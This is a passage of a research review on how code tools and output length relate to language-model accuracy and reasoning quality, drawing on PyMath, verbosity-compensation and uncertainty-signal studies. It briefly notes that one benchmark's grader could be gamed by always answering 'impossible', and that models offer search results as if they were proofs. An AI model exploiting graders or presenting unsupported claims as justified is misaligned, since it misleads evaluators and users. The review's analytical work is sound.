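Most of the unfinished calculations were within the models' ability. Qwen3-4B had correctly answered 80% of the questions involved when it reasoned in words. The researchers also tested a tool that always returned the right final answer, whatever the model entered. Accuracy rose to 89.2% for Qwen3-4B and 93.4% for Qwen3-32B, so these two models could usually use a correct result and had mostly been entering the wrong calculation. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, below its score with plain reasoning. It sometimes failed to report the right answer even after the tool supplied it.

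Making the models do more work before answering raised their accuracy. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide, whenever a model was about to answer, whether to send it back to check its evidence and calculate again. On questions the classifier wasn't trained on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to explain its plan in words before using the calculator again. That recovered about three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. Qwen3-32B improved only from 73.3% to 77.4%, perhaps because more of its loss came from the format, which extra calls don't change.

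Image models also fail by using tools too little. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without its zoom tool. The model hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. Human reviewers looked at a sample of 100 of these and thought it should have called the tool on 82.

An answer in tool mode may therefore be short either because the code did the work or because the model skipped it.

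### Who needed the calculator?

All three models did much better with a working calculator than with a useless one, which at first suggests that the calculator helped them. The researchers counted the questions each model got right with the working calculator but wrong with the useless one, then checked how many of those it could also solve by plain reasoning.

| Model | Questions the calculator helped with | Also solved by plain reasoning | Needed the calculator |
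| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 70 (10.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 40 (6.0%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 36 (4.6%) |

Most of the calculator's benefit came from repairing damage caused by the tool-mode setup. Even the 70 questions for Qwen3-4B are less than 3% of the total, and some of them may be luck. Qwen3-4B also got about 950 questions wrong with the calculator that it had solved without it.

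This result is a problem for the compensation reading, at least on easy arithmetic. If a model writes out its steps because it can't calculate reliably, a calculator should reduce its errors. Here it increased them, and the models were already right about nine times out of ten without it, so there was little weakness for the written steps to compensate for. "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72" is how a model does the sum in text, much as a person might do it on paper.

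Without token counts, the experiment can't show whether the models wrote more steps than they needed. A model might reach 91% only because it checks everything twice. A prompt that left room for reasoning before the answer might also have removed much of the loss. So the results are much stronger evidence that these models didn't need a calculator than that calculators are harmful.

The losses were also small on HotPotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.5 points lower in tool mode than with plain reasoning. A model that misses one passage may still know the fact or find it elsewhere, whereas a missed step in an arithmetic problem usually makes the answer wrong.

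### When the calculation is hard

The compensation reading is more plausible when models struggle to calculate. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave several models a calculator for GSM-Hard, a version of the same school problems with much larger numbers. The calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model, but it also spoiled some correct ones. The models were poor judges of when they needed it. Some called it on almost every question where it couldn't help, while others, including GPT-5.5, often didn't use it when it would have helped.

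The gains are much larger on problems that require a long search. *MathConstraint* (2026) has 329 combinatorial problems, in which a model must find an arrangement that satisfies a set of conditions. With Python, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 80.9% for GPT-5.5, from 51.7% to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 18.5% to 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Python could clearly supply something these models lacked, but the model that gained the most was not the one that reasoned the longest. *MathConstraint* attributes Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score without tools to the fact that it reasoned less than the others and settled on arrangements that break the conditions. It answered too soon because it could not search for a valid arrangement in text alone.

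*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) is a more direct test because it reports both accuracy and length for three open-weights models on contest mathematics. The table shows each model's results without Python, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 68.8% → 64.7% | 6,157 → 4,276 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 29.9% → 40.4% | 2,238 → 1,276 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.5% → 74.4% | 9,195 → 8,848 |

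Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote 31% less with Python, but its accuracy fell by 4.1 points. The paper suggests that the model called the tool too early and skipped steps that the harder problems required. The drop resembles Qwen3-Instruct's decline in TopBench, but it could be partly chance because contest problem sets are small. The model may also have saved less than 31%, because the table counts reasoning tokens, which may not include the code.

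GPT-OSS-20B gained almost as many points as Qwen3-30B-Instruct lost, and its reasoning shrank by only 4%. The model probably used Python to check results or try out ideas rather than to replace written calculation.

Without Python, Qwen3-Coder-30B was by far the weakest of the three models and wrote the least, about a quarter as much as GPT-OSS-20B, the most accurate. This conflicts with the compensation reading, because if weak models made up for poor calculation by writing more, Qwen3-Coder-30B should have written the most. Its gains from Python do fit that reading, since its accuracy improved the most and its length fell by the largest percentage.

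## Better answers with thinner reasoning: the PyMath experiment

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven proprietary models competition mathematics problems that Python can help with but can't fully solve. Python raised the models' average accuracy, whereas the calculator in the school-arithmetic experiment lowered it. But the solutions written with Python left out more of the argument, so the tool may have weakened the reasoning behind the answers.

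The paper calls this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For instance, it may check many cases and offer the result in place of a proof. Using code for a precise calculation, such as finding a root, doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

### A right answer and a justified one

One of the paper's examples is to find how many cells a "lame king" can visit on a 7 × 7 grid, starting in the top-left corner, without visiting any of them twice. A lame king is a chess piece that can move to any neighboring cell except those in its own column.

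With Python available, o4-mini correctly answered 43. But its attempt to prove that 43 is the maximum begins with a count that shows only that a tour of all 49 cells would take at least seven moves. It then asserts that a "sharper" count gives 43, without doing that count, and mentions that a computer search could find a suitable path.

A complete proof is much shorter than o4-mini's solution:

- Every move takes the king to a neighboring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 cells. The king can therefore visit at most 22 cells in the odd columns, or 43 in total.
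- It can reach 43 by zigzagging down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4 and down columns 5 and 6, then stepping into column 7.

In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, which are the only ones. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others. A script can't try every starting number, so the search isn't a proof.

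One inequality would have made it a proof. If the set starts at n, the largest possible product is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the smallest possible sum of two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A solution therefore requires

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. A program that checks the first six starting numbers then settles the question. Gemini had already written down n² − 3n − 18 = 0, the equation at the edge of this inequality, but used it only to find the solution at 6. Searching by computer was a reasonable method here, and the model was missing only a reason to stop.

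Whether a missing argument matters depends on the task. In *MathConstraint*, the grader checks only the arrangement a model submits. A valid arrangement needs no further argument, so a model loses nothing by searching for it with code. But 30.7% of the problems have no valid arrangement, and on those the grader only compares the model's claim with the known answer. A model that always answered "impossible" would score 30.7% without justifying anything.

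Models also give right answers without valid proofs when they have no tools. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience graded proofs that models wrote without agentic tools. On problems from a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini and almost 30% for o3. Access to Python can therefore explain at most part of why models' proofs are incomplete.

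### The problems and the four measures

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues started with 3,472 problems from four collections and had GPT-5 select those for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. The resulting benchmark, PyMath, has 1,679 problems, 1,000 for evaluation and the rest for training. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of 40 problems, both agreed with only 76.2% of GPT-5's choices for this category.

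Each model answered the 1,000 evaluation problems with and without access to its maker's code interpreter. Using it was optional. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, so some solutions produced with access to the interpreter contain no code.

The experiment used four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right.
- The missing-step rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. GPT-5 makes the comparison and is supposed to accept equivalent reasoning.
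- For pairwise wins, GPT-5 compares the same model's solutions with and without Python. It scores each from 0 to 5 for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and the solution with the lower average wins.
- The step score comes from a small model trained on about 800,000 labeled steps to recognize faulty ones.

The last three measures cover only solutions with the right answer. Otherwise, the reasoning scores could fall simply because the model failed more problems, or rise because it failed fewer.

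Including wrong solutions can also distort comparisons in less obvious ways. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) rated 13 models on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity, normally comparing two proofs only if both were correct and complete. When incorrect proofs were included, the five most accurate models did worse on 18 of 20 ratings. Weaker models' wrong proofs often looked simple because they were very high-level.

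### What changed with Python

Each cell gives the text-only figure, then the figure with Python, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Missing steps | Pairwise wins | Step score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
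| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

These averages follow from the seven rows. The paper prints slightly different text-only averages for accuracy (37.6) and missing steps (45.9), probably by mistake.

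Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points on average, and all three measures of reasoning got somewhat worse. The most consistent change was in the missing-step rate, which rose for every model. However, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 won more of the pairwise comparisons with Python than without it. These two models also gained the most accuracy, 19.3 and 12.5 points.

Several of the pairwise results could be due to chance. If solutions were compared only when both were right, the comparison for GPT-4.1 covers at most 246 problems, the number it solved without Python. That makes the standard error at least 3 percentage points, and its text-only solutions won only 54.4% of the time. By the same estimate, text-only solutions were clearly better for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and solutions with Python were clearly better for Claude Opus 4. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and the other three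 are too close to 50% to rule out chance.

The step score deserves the least weight. GPT-4.1-mini's text-only solutions score 93.0 and GPT-5's score 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring models handle long, complex reasoning badly. Claude Opus 4 also accounts for much of the average drop, which would be 3.2 points without it instead of 5.6.

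### Do the measures favor written proofs?

A model solves more problems with Python than without it, and the extra ones are presumably harder. Megagon Labs' *TIM*, the public code for the experiment, calculates the missing-step rate from one file of responses at a time, so a model's two averages probably cover different problems. o4-mini solved 451 problems without Python and 644 with it. If it solved the same 451 again with the same missing-step rate, a rate of 52.5% on the other 193 would account for the whole increase in its average, from 45.5% to 47.6%. Pairwise wins avoid this problem because they compare two solutions to the same question.

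The reference solutions are also written proofs, and a valid solution may take another route. Even without Python, GPT-5 lacked 38.8% of the reference steps on problems it got right. Some of those missing steps must have been real gaps, but its own approach probably didn't need others. The average increase with Python, 2.6 points, is small compared with this baseline.

Code can also do part of a derivation. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) argues that it should do nearly all of it, with words used only for planning. In the model trained this way, 99.2% of final answers came from the interpreter's output. A grader looking for the steps of a written proof might mark many as missing even if the program carried them out. That doesn't explain the gap in Gemini's search for consecutive integers, though, because neither its code nor its prose ruled out larger numbers.

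GPT-5 is a fairly good judge of proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that it matched human verdicts 89.3% of the time, while two humans agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. Any preference for its own solutions should mostly cancel out, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. GPT-5 is less reliable on hard problems, though. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), it accepted 7 of 48 olympiad proofs, all of which had critical errors.

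Automatic graders can also score solutions with code unfairly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes one that gave near-zero scores to correct proofs when they came after a failed first attempt. Human graders ignored the failed attempt. Solutions with Python often include failed attempts, so GPT-5 may have marked them down for the same reason. If so, the penalty was too small to stop Claude Opus 4 from winning with Python.

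The bias could also go the other way. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that model judges tended to give some credit to coherent mathematics even when it had nothing to do with the problem. Such a judge might reward the irrelevant count in o4-mini's solution to the lame-king problem.

### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that a model's reasoning became less coherent as it made more tool calls, and they take this as evidence that the tool causes the decline. But as with the similar finding by Su and colleagues, hard problems could lead to both more calls and less coherent reasoning. A better test would set random limits on the number of calls for the same problems. The comparison between models also doesn't fit a simple pattern of more tool use causing worse reasoning, since Claude Opus 4 used Python on almost every problem and did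 best in the pairwise comparisons.

For nearly all the models, GPT-5 also found more logical errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies in the solutions with Python, and fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic. The researchers measured how often each type of error occurred rather than its share of all errors, so the increase in logical errors isn't just a result of there being fewer arithmetic errors. The share of solutions with no errors fell too.

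The drop in arithmetic errors is what we would expect if the models moved calculation into code. It also suggests that a code interpreter fixes only one kind of weak reasoning. In the lame-king problem, o4-mini needed the idea of alternating columns, which reliable arithmetic would not have supplied.

The researchers also read some of the solutions themselves. They chose from "high-risk" Python solutions, which had the right answer but lost to the text-only solution and had at least one step that the scoring model had flagged. For each model, they read the ten with the highest missing-step rates. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%).

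The sample contains the most suspicious cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among all solutions with Python. Even in this sample, 32 of the 70 solutions didn't have the problem, although they had scored badly on every automatic measure. Text-only solutions also skip steps, so a similar reading of them would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers didn't report one.

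### Instructions and retraining

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to improve GPT-4.1's reasoning when it had access to Python. The first was a one-sentence instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

The preferred answers were solutions GPT-4.1 had written under the instruction. To make the rejected answers, GPT-4.1 rewrote passages of the same solutions to rely on code output and skip steps, without changing the results. The two answers in each pair therefore differed in reasoning but not in correctness.

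| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Wins against ordinary Python version | Step score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| Python, with instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| Python, after retraining | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

The instruction improved the reasoning slightly but removed most of the accuracy gain from Python. Some of the right answers may have depended on searches that the model couldn't replace with a derivation, although a difference of 19 problems in 1,000 could also be due to chance.

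Retraining worked better. The retrained model's solutions left out fewer reference steps than even the text-only version's, and GPT-5 preferred them to the ordinary Python version's in 58.2% of comparisons. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or six problems, so retraining mostly changed how the model presented its solutions. Its step score fell, which is some evidence against the reasoning itself having become sounder. The rejected passages left out derivations, so the training may have mainly taught the model to write out more steps.

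### Missing steps and missing words

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report no solution lengths, so we can't tell from PyMath whether Python made the solutions shorter. A solution can lack many steps and still be long. For example, Claude Opus 4's printed attempt at a problem about sets of points is full of remarks about debugging its code. The model arrives at the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n after finding that it fits for n = 2, 3 and 4, but the printed part contains no proof. The paper's nearest measure of length is the number of lines in each block of code, which had no significant correlation with the missing-step rate.

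Nobody seems to have repeated the PyMath comparison with newer models, but two studies from 2026 address related questions. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, reports that tool calls can shorten mathematical reasoning without necessarily improving the answer. It judges mathematical reasoning by gains in accuracy, although PyMath suggests that accuracy is an unsafe measure of reasoning.

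*ReVision* measures both length and accuracy on questions about images. With search and Python, Qwen3.5-397B used 38% fewer reasoning tokens per question, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1%. But its answers to 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 12% must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these answers would have changed between two runs even with the same setup.

Asking for more reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy, which suggests that the shorter reasoning had not caused the new errors. A prompt to think more before acting raised accuracy by 0.2 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 and 5.6 points on two others. Letting the model call for a fresh look at the image and the evidence so far raised accuracy on all three, by 2.8 to 7.5 points. Across all six sets, this option used only 5% more reasoning tokens than ordinary tool use, so how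 the model used the extra tokens evidently mattered more than how many it used.

Petrov and colleagues found that short proofs can be complete or full of gaps. They measured wordiness by having a strong model shorten each correct proof as far as possible without changing its logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most concise proofs and were among the three most accurate models. But when the researchers strongly urged models to be brief, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 points, because the models began to skip essential steps or state them without proof.

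## Wordy answers as a sign of uncertainty

One explanation for wordy answers is that a model writes more when it is unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested this idea in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* and called it "verbosity compensation". They found that wordy answers were more often wrong, and experiments on newer reasoning models mostly show the same pattern. But length predicts error only moderately well, and only when comparing answers from the same model in the same mode.

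### Fourteen models and a three-word limit

Zhang and colleagues define verbosity compensation as giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, despite being asked to be concise. To make this easy to measure, they used 2,359 questions whose correct answers have at most three words. They prompted the model for a three-word answer, with no explanation and no repetition of the question, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

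Four of the five datasets ask for a fact from a supplied text, such as a research paper (Qasper) or a whole book or film script (NarrativeQA). The fifth, MMLU, contains exam questions with the multiple-choice options given as hints. The 14 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, all long superseded.

The researchers read verbose answers that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types.

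| Type | Asked for | Correct answer | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the question | Genus with more species | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing candidates | Costumes in a story | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Vagueness | Size of a dataset | 3029 | It is very large |
| Extra detail | Fastest 40-yard dash | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
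| Extra formatting | Activities in a story | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks |

The costume answer has only the three words the prompt requested, so the commas presumably counted as tokens. A token in this study seems to be a word or a punctuation mark, not the usual unit.

The kinds of wordiness varied by dataset. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on MMLU (68% of the answers sorted by type) and most often listed possible answers on Qasper (48%).

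### Open and closed models

Every model gave some answers over the limit on every dataset. The reported averages range from 13.62% of answers for Llama-3-70B to 74.19% for Mistral-7B. The average is 39.80% for the seven open-weights models and 28.96% for the seven proprietary ones.

The average given for Mistral-7B must be wrong, because it is higher than the model's rate on any of the five datasets, even its highest, 63.81% on Qasper. Zhang and colleagues print two rates for NarrativeQA, 14.20% and 41.40%. The second appears more often and gives Mistral-7B an average of 53.63%, which would lower the open-weights average to 36.9%.

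Even the corrected difference depends on Mistral's two models, which have the highest rates of the 14. Without them, the open-weights average is 30.4%, close to the proprietary figure. One of the two, Mixtral-8x7B, also has identical results on two datasets, probably because of a copying error. The study is therefore poor evidence that open-weights models in general are wordier.

### The gap between short and long answers

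Zhang and colleagues compared quality by subtracting a model's average recall on its verbose answers from its average recall on its concise ones. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. If the correct answer is "Dracula", the response "Dracula or Pistacia" gets full recall, although it doesn't answer the question. Extra words can raise recall but never lower it, so this measure favors long answers. That makes a finding that long answers score worse more convincing.

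Wordy answers scored worse than concise ones in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. The average gap was 12.1 percentage points. The largest was 27.6, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, where concise answers scored 55.8% and wordy ones 28.2%. That model exceeded the length limit on only about 69 of the 500 Qasper questions, perhaps the hardest ones for it. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, had an above-average gap of 15.5 points, so being a stronger model didn't eliminate the gap.

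The extra words rarely contained the answer. When the researchers cut Llama-3-8B's verbose Qasper answers after four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9% to 43.1%, so nearly all the text after that point could be considered padding. Wordiness could still be a sign of uncertainty, since a model could write useless text because it is unsure.

For longer answers, the researchers asked two models to reason in steps of fewer than ten tokens and counted a response as verbose if any step was longer. Recall was 11 to 25 points lower for the verbose responses. This measures the wordiness of single steps, so a solution with 40 short steps would count as concise.

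### Were the models unsure?

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models. They used perplexity for the three open-weights models, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it writes. For the proprietary model, they sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models.

They suggest that the first token explains the connection between uncertainty and wordiness. When a model is uncertain, it may start with a safe word, which then commits it to a longer phrase. Asked for the average sentence length in a dataset (correct answer 15.5), Llama-3-8B assigned a 48% probability to starting with "Average", 29% to a quotation mark and 18% to "15". It wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". On a question it answered correctly and briefly, the number's first token had a 98% probability.

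But a model can also be unsure about wording rather than facts. In another of the printed examples, Llama-3-8B answered "13 times larger" in quotation marks. It had assigned a 59% probability to starting with a quotation mark and 36% to starting with "13", so most of its uncertainty could be about punctuation.

### Passing long answers to a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy. A weaker model answers first, and if its answer is over the limit, the system discards it and asks a stronger model. With Mistral-7B backed up by GPT-4o, they report that the rate of verbose answers fell from 63.81% to 16.16%, but the first number is Mistral's rate on Qasper and the second is the pair's average over all five datasets. The rate fell from 63.81% to 16.60% on Qasper alone, and from 53.63% to 16.16% over all five.

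A drop this large is unsurprising, because an answer stays verbose only if both models exceed the limit. If they did so independently, the expected rate on each dataset would be the product of their two rates. Comparing that with the actual rate gives a rough test of whether some questions draw long answers from any model.

| Pair | Predicted if unrelated | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-4o | 15.1% | 16.2% |
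| Llama-3-8B, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.6% |

All three actual rates are higher than predicted, so the question matters somewhat. But the overlap is modest, and close to zero for the first pair. Verbosity in this study seems to depend largely on how a particular model handles a particular question.

The same method can save money by sending only some answers to the expensive model. It gave better scores for the cost than choosing answers at random, and for Mistral-7B and GPT-4o it also beat choosing the answers with the highest perplexity. However, the scores were measured with F1, which penalizes extra words, so replacing a long answer with a short one can raise the score even if both contain the same fact.

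### What the limit measures

A model that writes four words when asked for three has failed to follow an instruction, regardless of what it knows. The researchers tried other prompts on Llama-3-8B, and the rates of verbose answers given here are calculated from the recall figures they report. On MMLU, asking only for an answer "as concise as possible" raised the rate from about 21% to 39%. On Qasper, a shorter version of the original prompt lowered it from 68% to 48%. The model's knowledge was the same each time. The gap in recall persisted under every prompt, so it is a more reliable finding than the rates.

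Average recall was also highest with the loosest prompt, by 5.5 points on MMLU and 7.7 on Qasper. Some of this gap may exist because longer answers tend to score higher on recall, but the strict limit may also have cut useful words.

Most of the questions also involve finding a fact rather than calculating. For example, identifying which costumes the teenagers wore doesn't require Python. The extra words may reflect doubt about the fact, but they can't be compensating for weak arithmetic, the explanation Ji and colleagues proposed for TopBench.

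Hard questions could explain both the length and the errors, as in the studies of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by pooling all 14 models' answers to the same questions, and still found gaps of 6.1 to 16.2 points. Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because a hard question can contribute more answers to the verbose group. The study appeared at a workshop in November 2025 as *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*. By then, other researchers were asking the same question about reasoning models.

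### Length as a warning of error

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the length of their output can vary far more than that of a three-word answer. Researchers usually measure how well length predicts error with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 100% means that every wrong answer is longer than every right one.

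In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six models built on Qwen2.5, using ten datasets and three prompts. Length predicted errors about as well as asking the model how confident it was, with average AUROCs within two or three points of each other. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models.

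In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used newer models to make a broader comparison of length with 12 other measures of uncertainty. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral answered 4,000 questions on mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia, three times each. The table shows AUROCs for six of the 13 measures, first over all answers and then within groups of answers of similar length.

| Measure | How it works | All answers | Similar lengths |
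| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Lens | Reads signs of doubt in the model's internal state, combined with predictive entropy | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| TokUR | Disturbs the model's weights slightly and measures the effect | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| Length | Counts generated tokens | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| Semantic entropy | Samples ten answers and compares their meanings | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Predictive entropy | Averages how spread out the next-token probabilities are | 67.3% | 65.9% |
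| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true | 56.7% | 55.6% |

Length ranked fourth of the 13 measures, although it is very easy to compute and is available for many proprietary models with hidden reasoning. In the last column, length fell to near 50% by design, because little difference in length was left to use. Several other measures stayed above 65% in that column, which is better evidence, since they must detect something about uncertainty that length misses.

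An AUROC of 68.6% means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer is longer nearly a third of the time. The median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the dataset, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. Length can help people decide which answers to check first, but a long answer alone is not good evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

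Braun and colleagues also showed that length can distort measures of uncertainty. They filled Gemma 4's reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on), then had it answer 24 easy questions, such as what color snow is. The padding never changed its answers. Measures that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with the padding, while measures that average it moved toward the low value of the predictable counting. Perplexity is based on an average, so predictable padding would tend to lower it. So the higher perplexity that Zhang and colleagues found in long answers is probably not just a side effect of length.

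### Where length works best

How well length signals uncertainty depends heavily on the kind of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from eight open-weights models, counting Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode as two. The AUROC of length ranged from 76% to 97% on mathematics problems with open answers, but from 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, a model that can't find a solution can go on trying for thousands of tokens, while on multiple choice it can guess and may be right.

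Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal of uncertainty only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi disputes this. On the MATH-500 problem set, models with and without reasoning training had nearly identical averages (87.2% and 87.8%), and the highest score, 92.9%, belonged to Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question, because Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge and multiple-choice tests, where answer length varies less. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models.

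Of the signals Althoubi compared, length was the least stable across benchmarks. It did worse outside MATH-500 for all eight models, by 8 to 22 points. Two of the four other benchmarks are multiple choice, which may account for much of the drop. The best single signal was agreement, or how often a model gives the same answer when asked eight times. Agreement takes eight answers to measure instead of one, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

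### Hard questions or failed attempts?

Devic and colleagues tested whether length predicts errors only because it identifies hard questions, in which case it would be little evidence about the reasoning in a particular answer. They used 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Length still predicted errors among questions with similar ratings, although less well on harder ones. But questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty.

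*ShorterBetter* (2025) rules out question difficulty as an explanation by comparing answers to the same question. Two small DeepSeek-R1 models each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model got right only some of the time, its wrong answers were longer than its correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

A few responses stuck in endless loops could still inflate those averages. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. But across six sets of mathematics problems, even among responses that finished well below the limit, longer ones were wrong more often.

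Training might have produced the pattern. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without this division. Length's average AUROC rose slightly in both cases, from 55.8% to 58.5% with the division and to 59.1% without it, so the division isn't necessary for the effect.

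These results support a link between length and failure, but not necessarily the idea that doubt makes a model write more. A model might start out confident, make a mistake, reach a contradiction and spend thousands of tokens trying other approaches, so that its wrong answer is long because the attempt failed. Two attempts at the same question can also follow different plans, so isolating the effect of wordiness would require comparing attempts that follow the same plan.

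### Words of doubt

A long answer would be better evidence of doubt if the extra text expressed doubt. Devic and colleagues counted words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to occur where a model could have continued in very different ways. For the model OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens where the model's choice was most uncertain gave an average AUROC of 73.8%, compared with 72.8% for length. They argue that these tokens are a key reason why length indicates uncertainty.

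Longer answers contain more of almost every word. Althoubi found that counting hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 80.7%. Adjusting for length lowered this to 47.4%, slightly worse than chance, so in this case the hedging words contributed nothing beyond length.

*SELFDOUBT*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares how often a model expresses doubt with how often it checks its work. Unlike a token count, this distinguishes long answers in which the model hedges and then tests the doubtful step from those in which it hedges and continues without checking. The paper describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

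Other measures of confidence also tend to fall as reasoning gets longer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains of thought on graduate-level questions came with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence also fell with longer reasoning in models that answer questions about images, on every measure of confidence it tested, even though reasoning step by step raised those models' confidence on average.

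### More text and better answers

Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. On AIME problems, turning it on raised average answer length from about 5,000 tokens to 16,000 and accuracy from 19% to 72%. On the easier MATH-500 set, length rose from 1,200 to 5,251 tokens and accuracy from 84% to 96%. Within each mode, however, longer answers to MATH-500 were much more likely to be wrong, and length predicted errors with AUROCs of 84% and 87%.

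If we knew only that long answers tend to be wrong, we would predict that turning reasoning on makes Qwen3-8B worse. TopBench's claim about wordy models similarly extends a pattern in single answers to a model's average.

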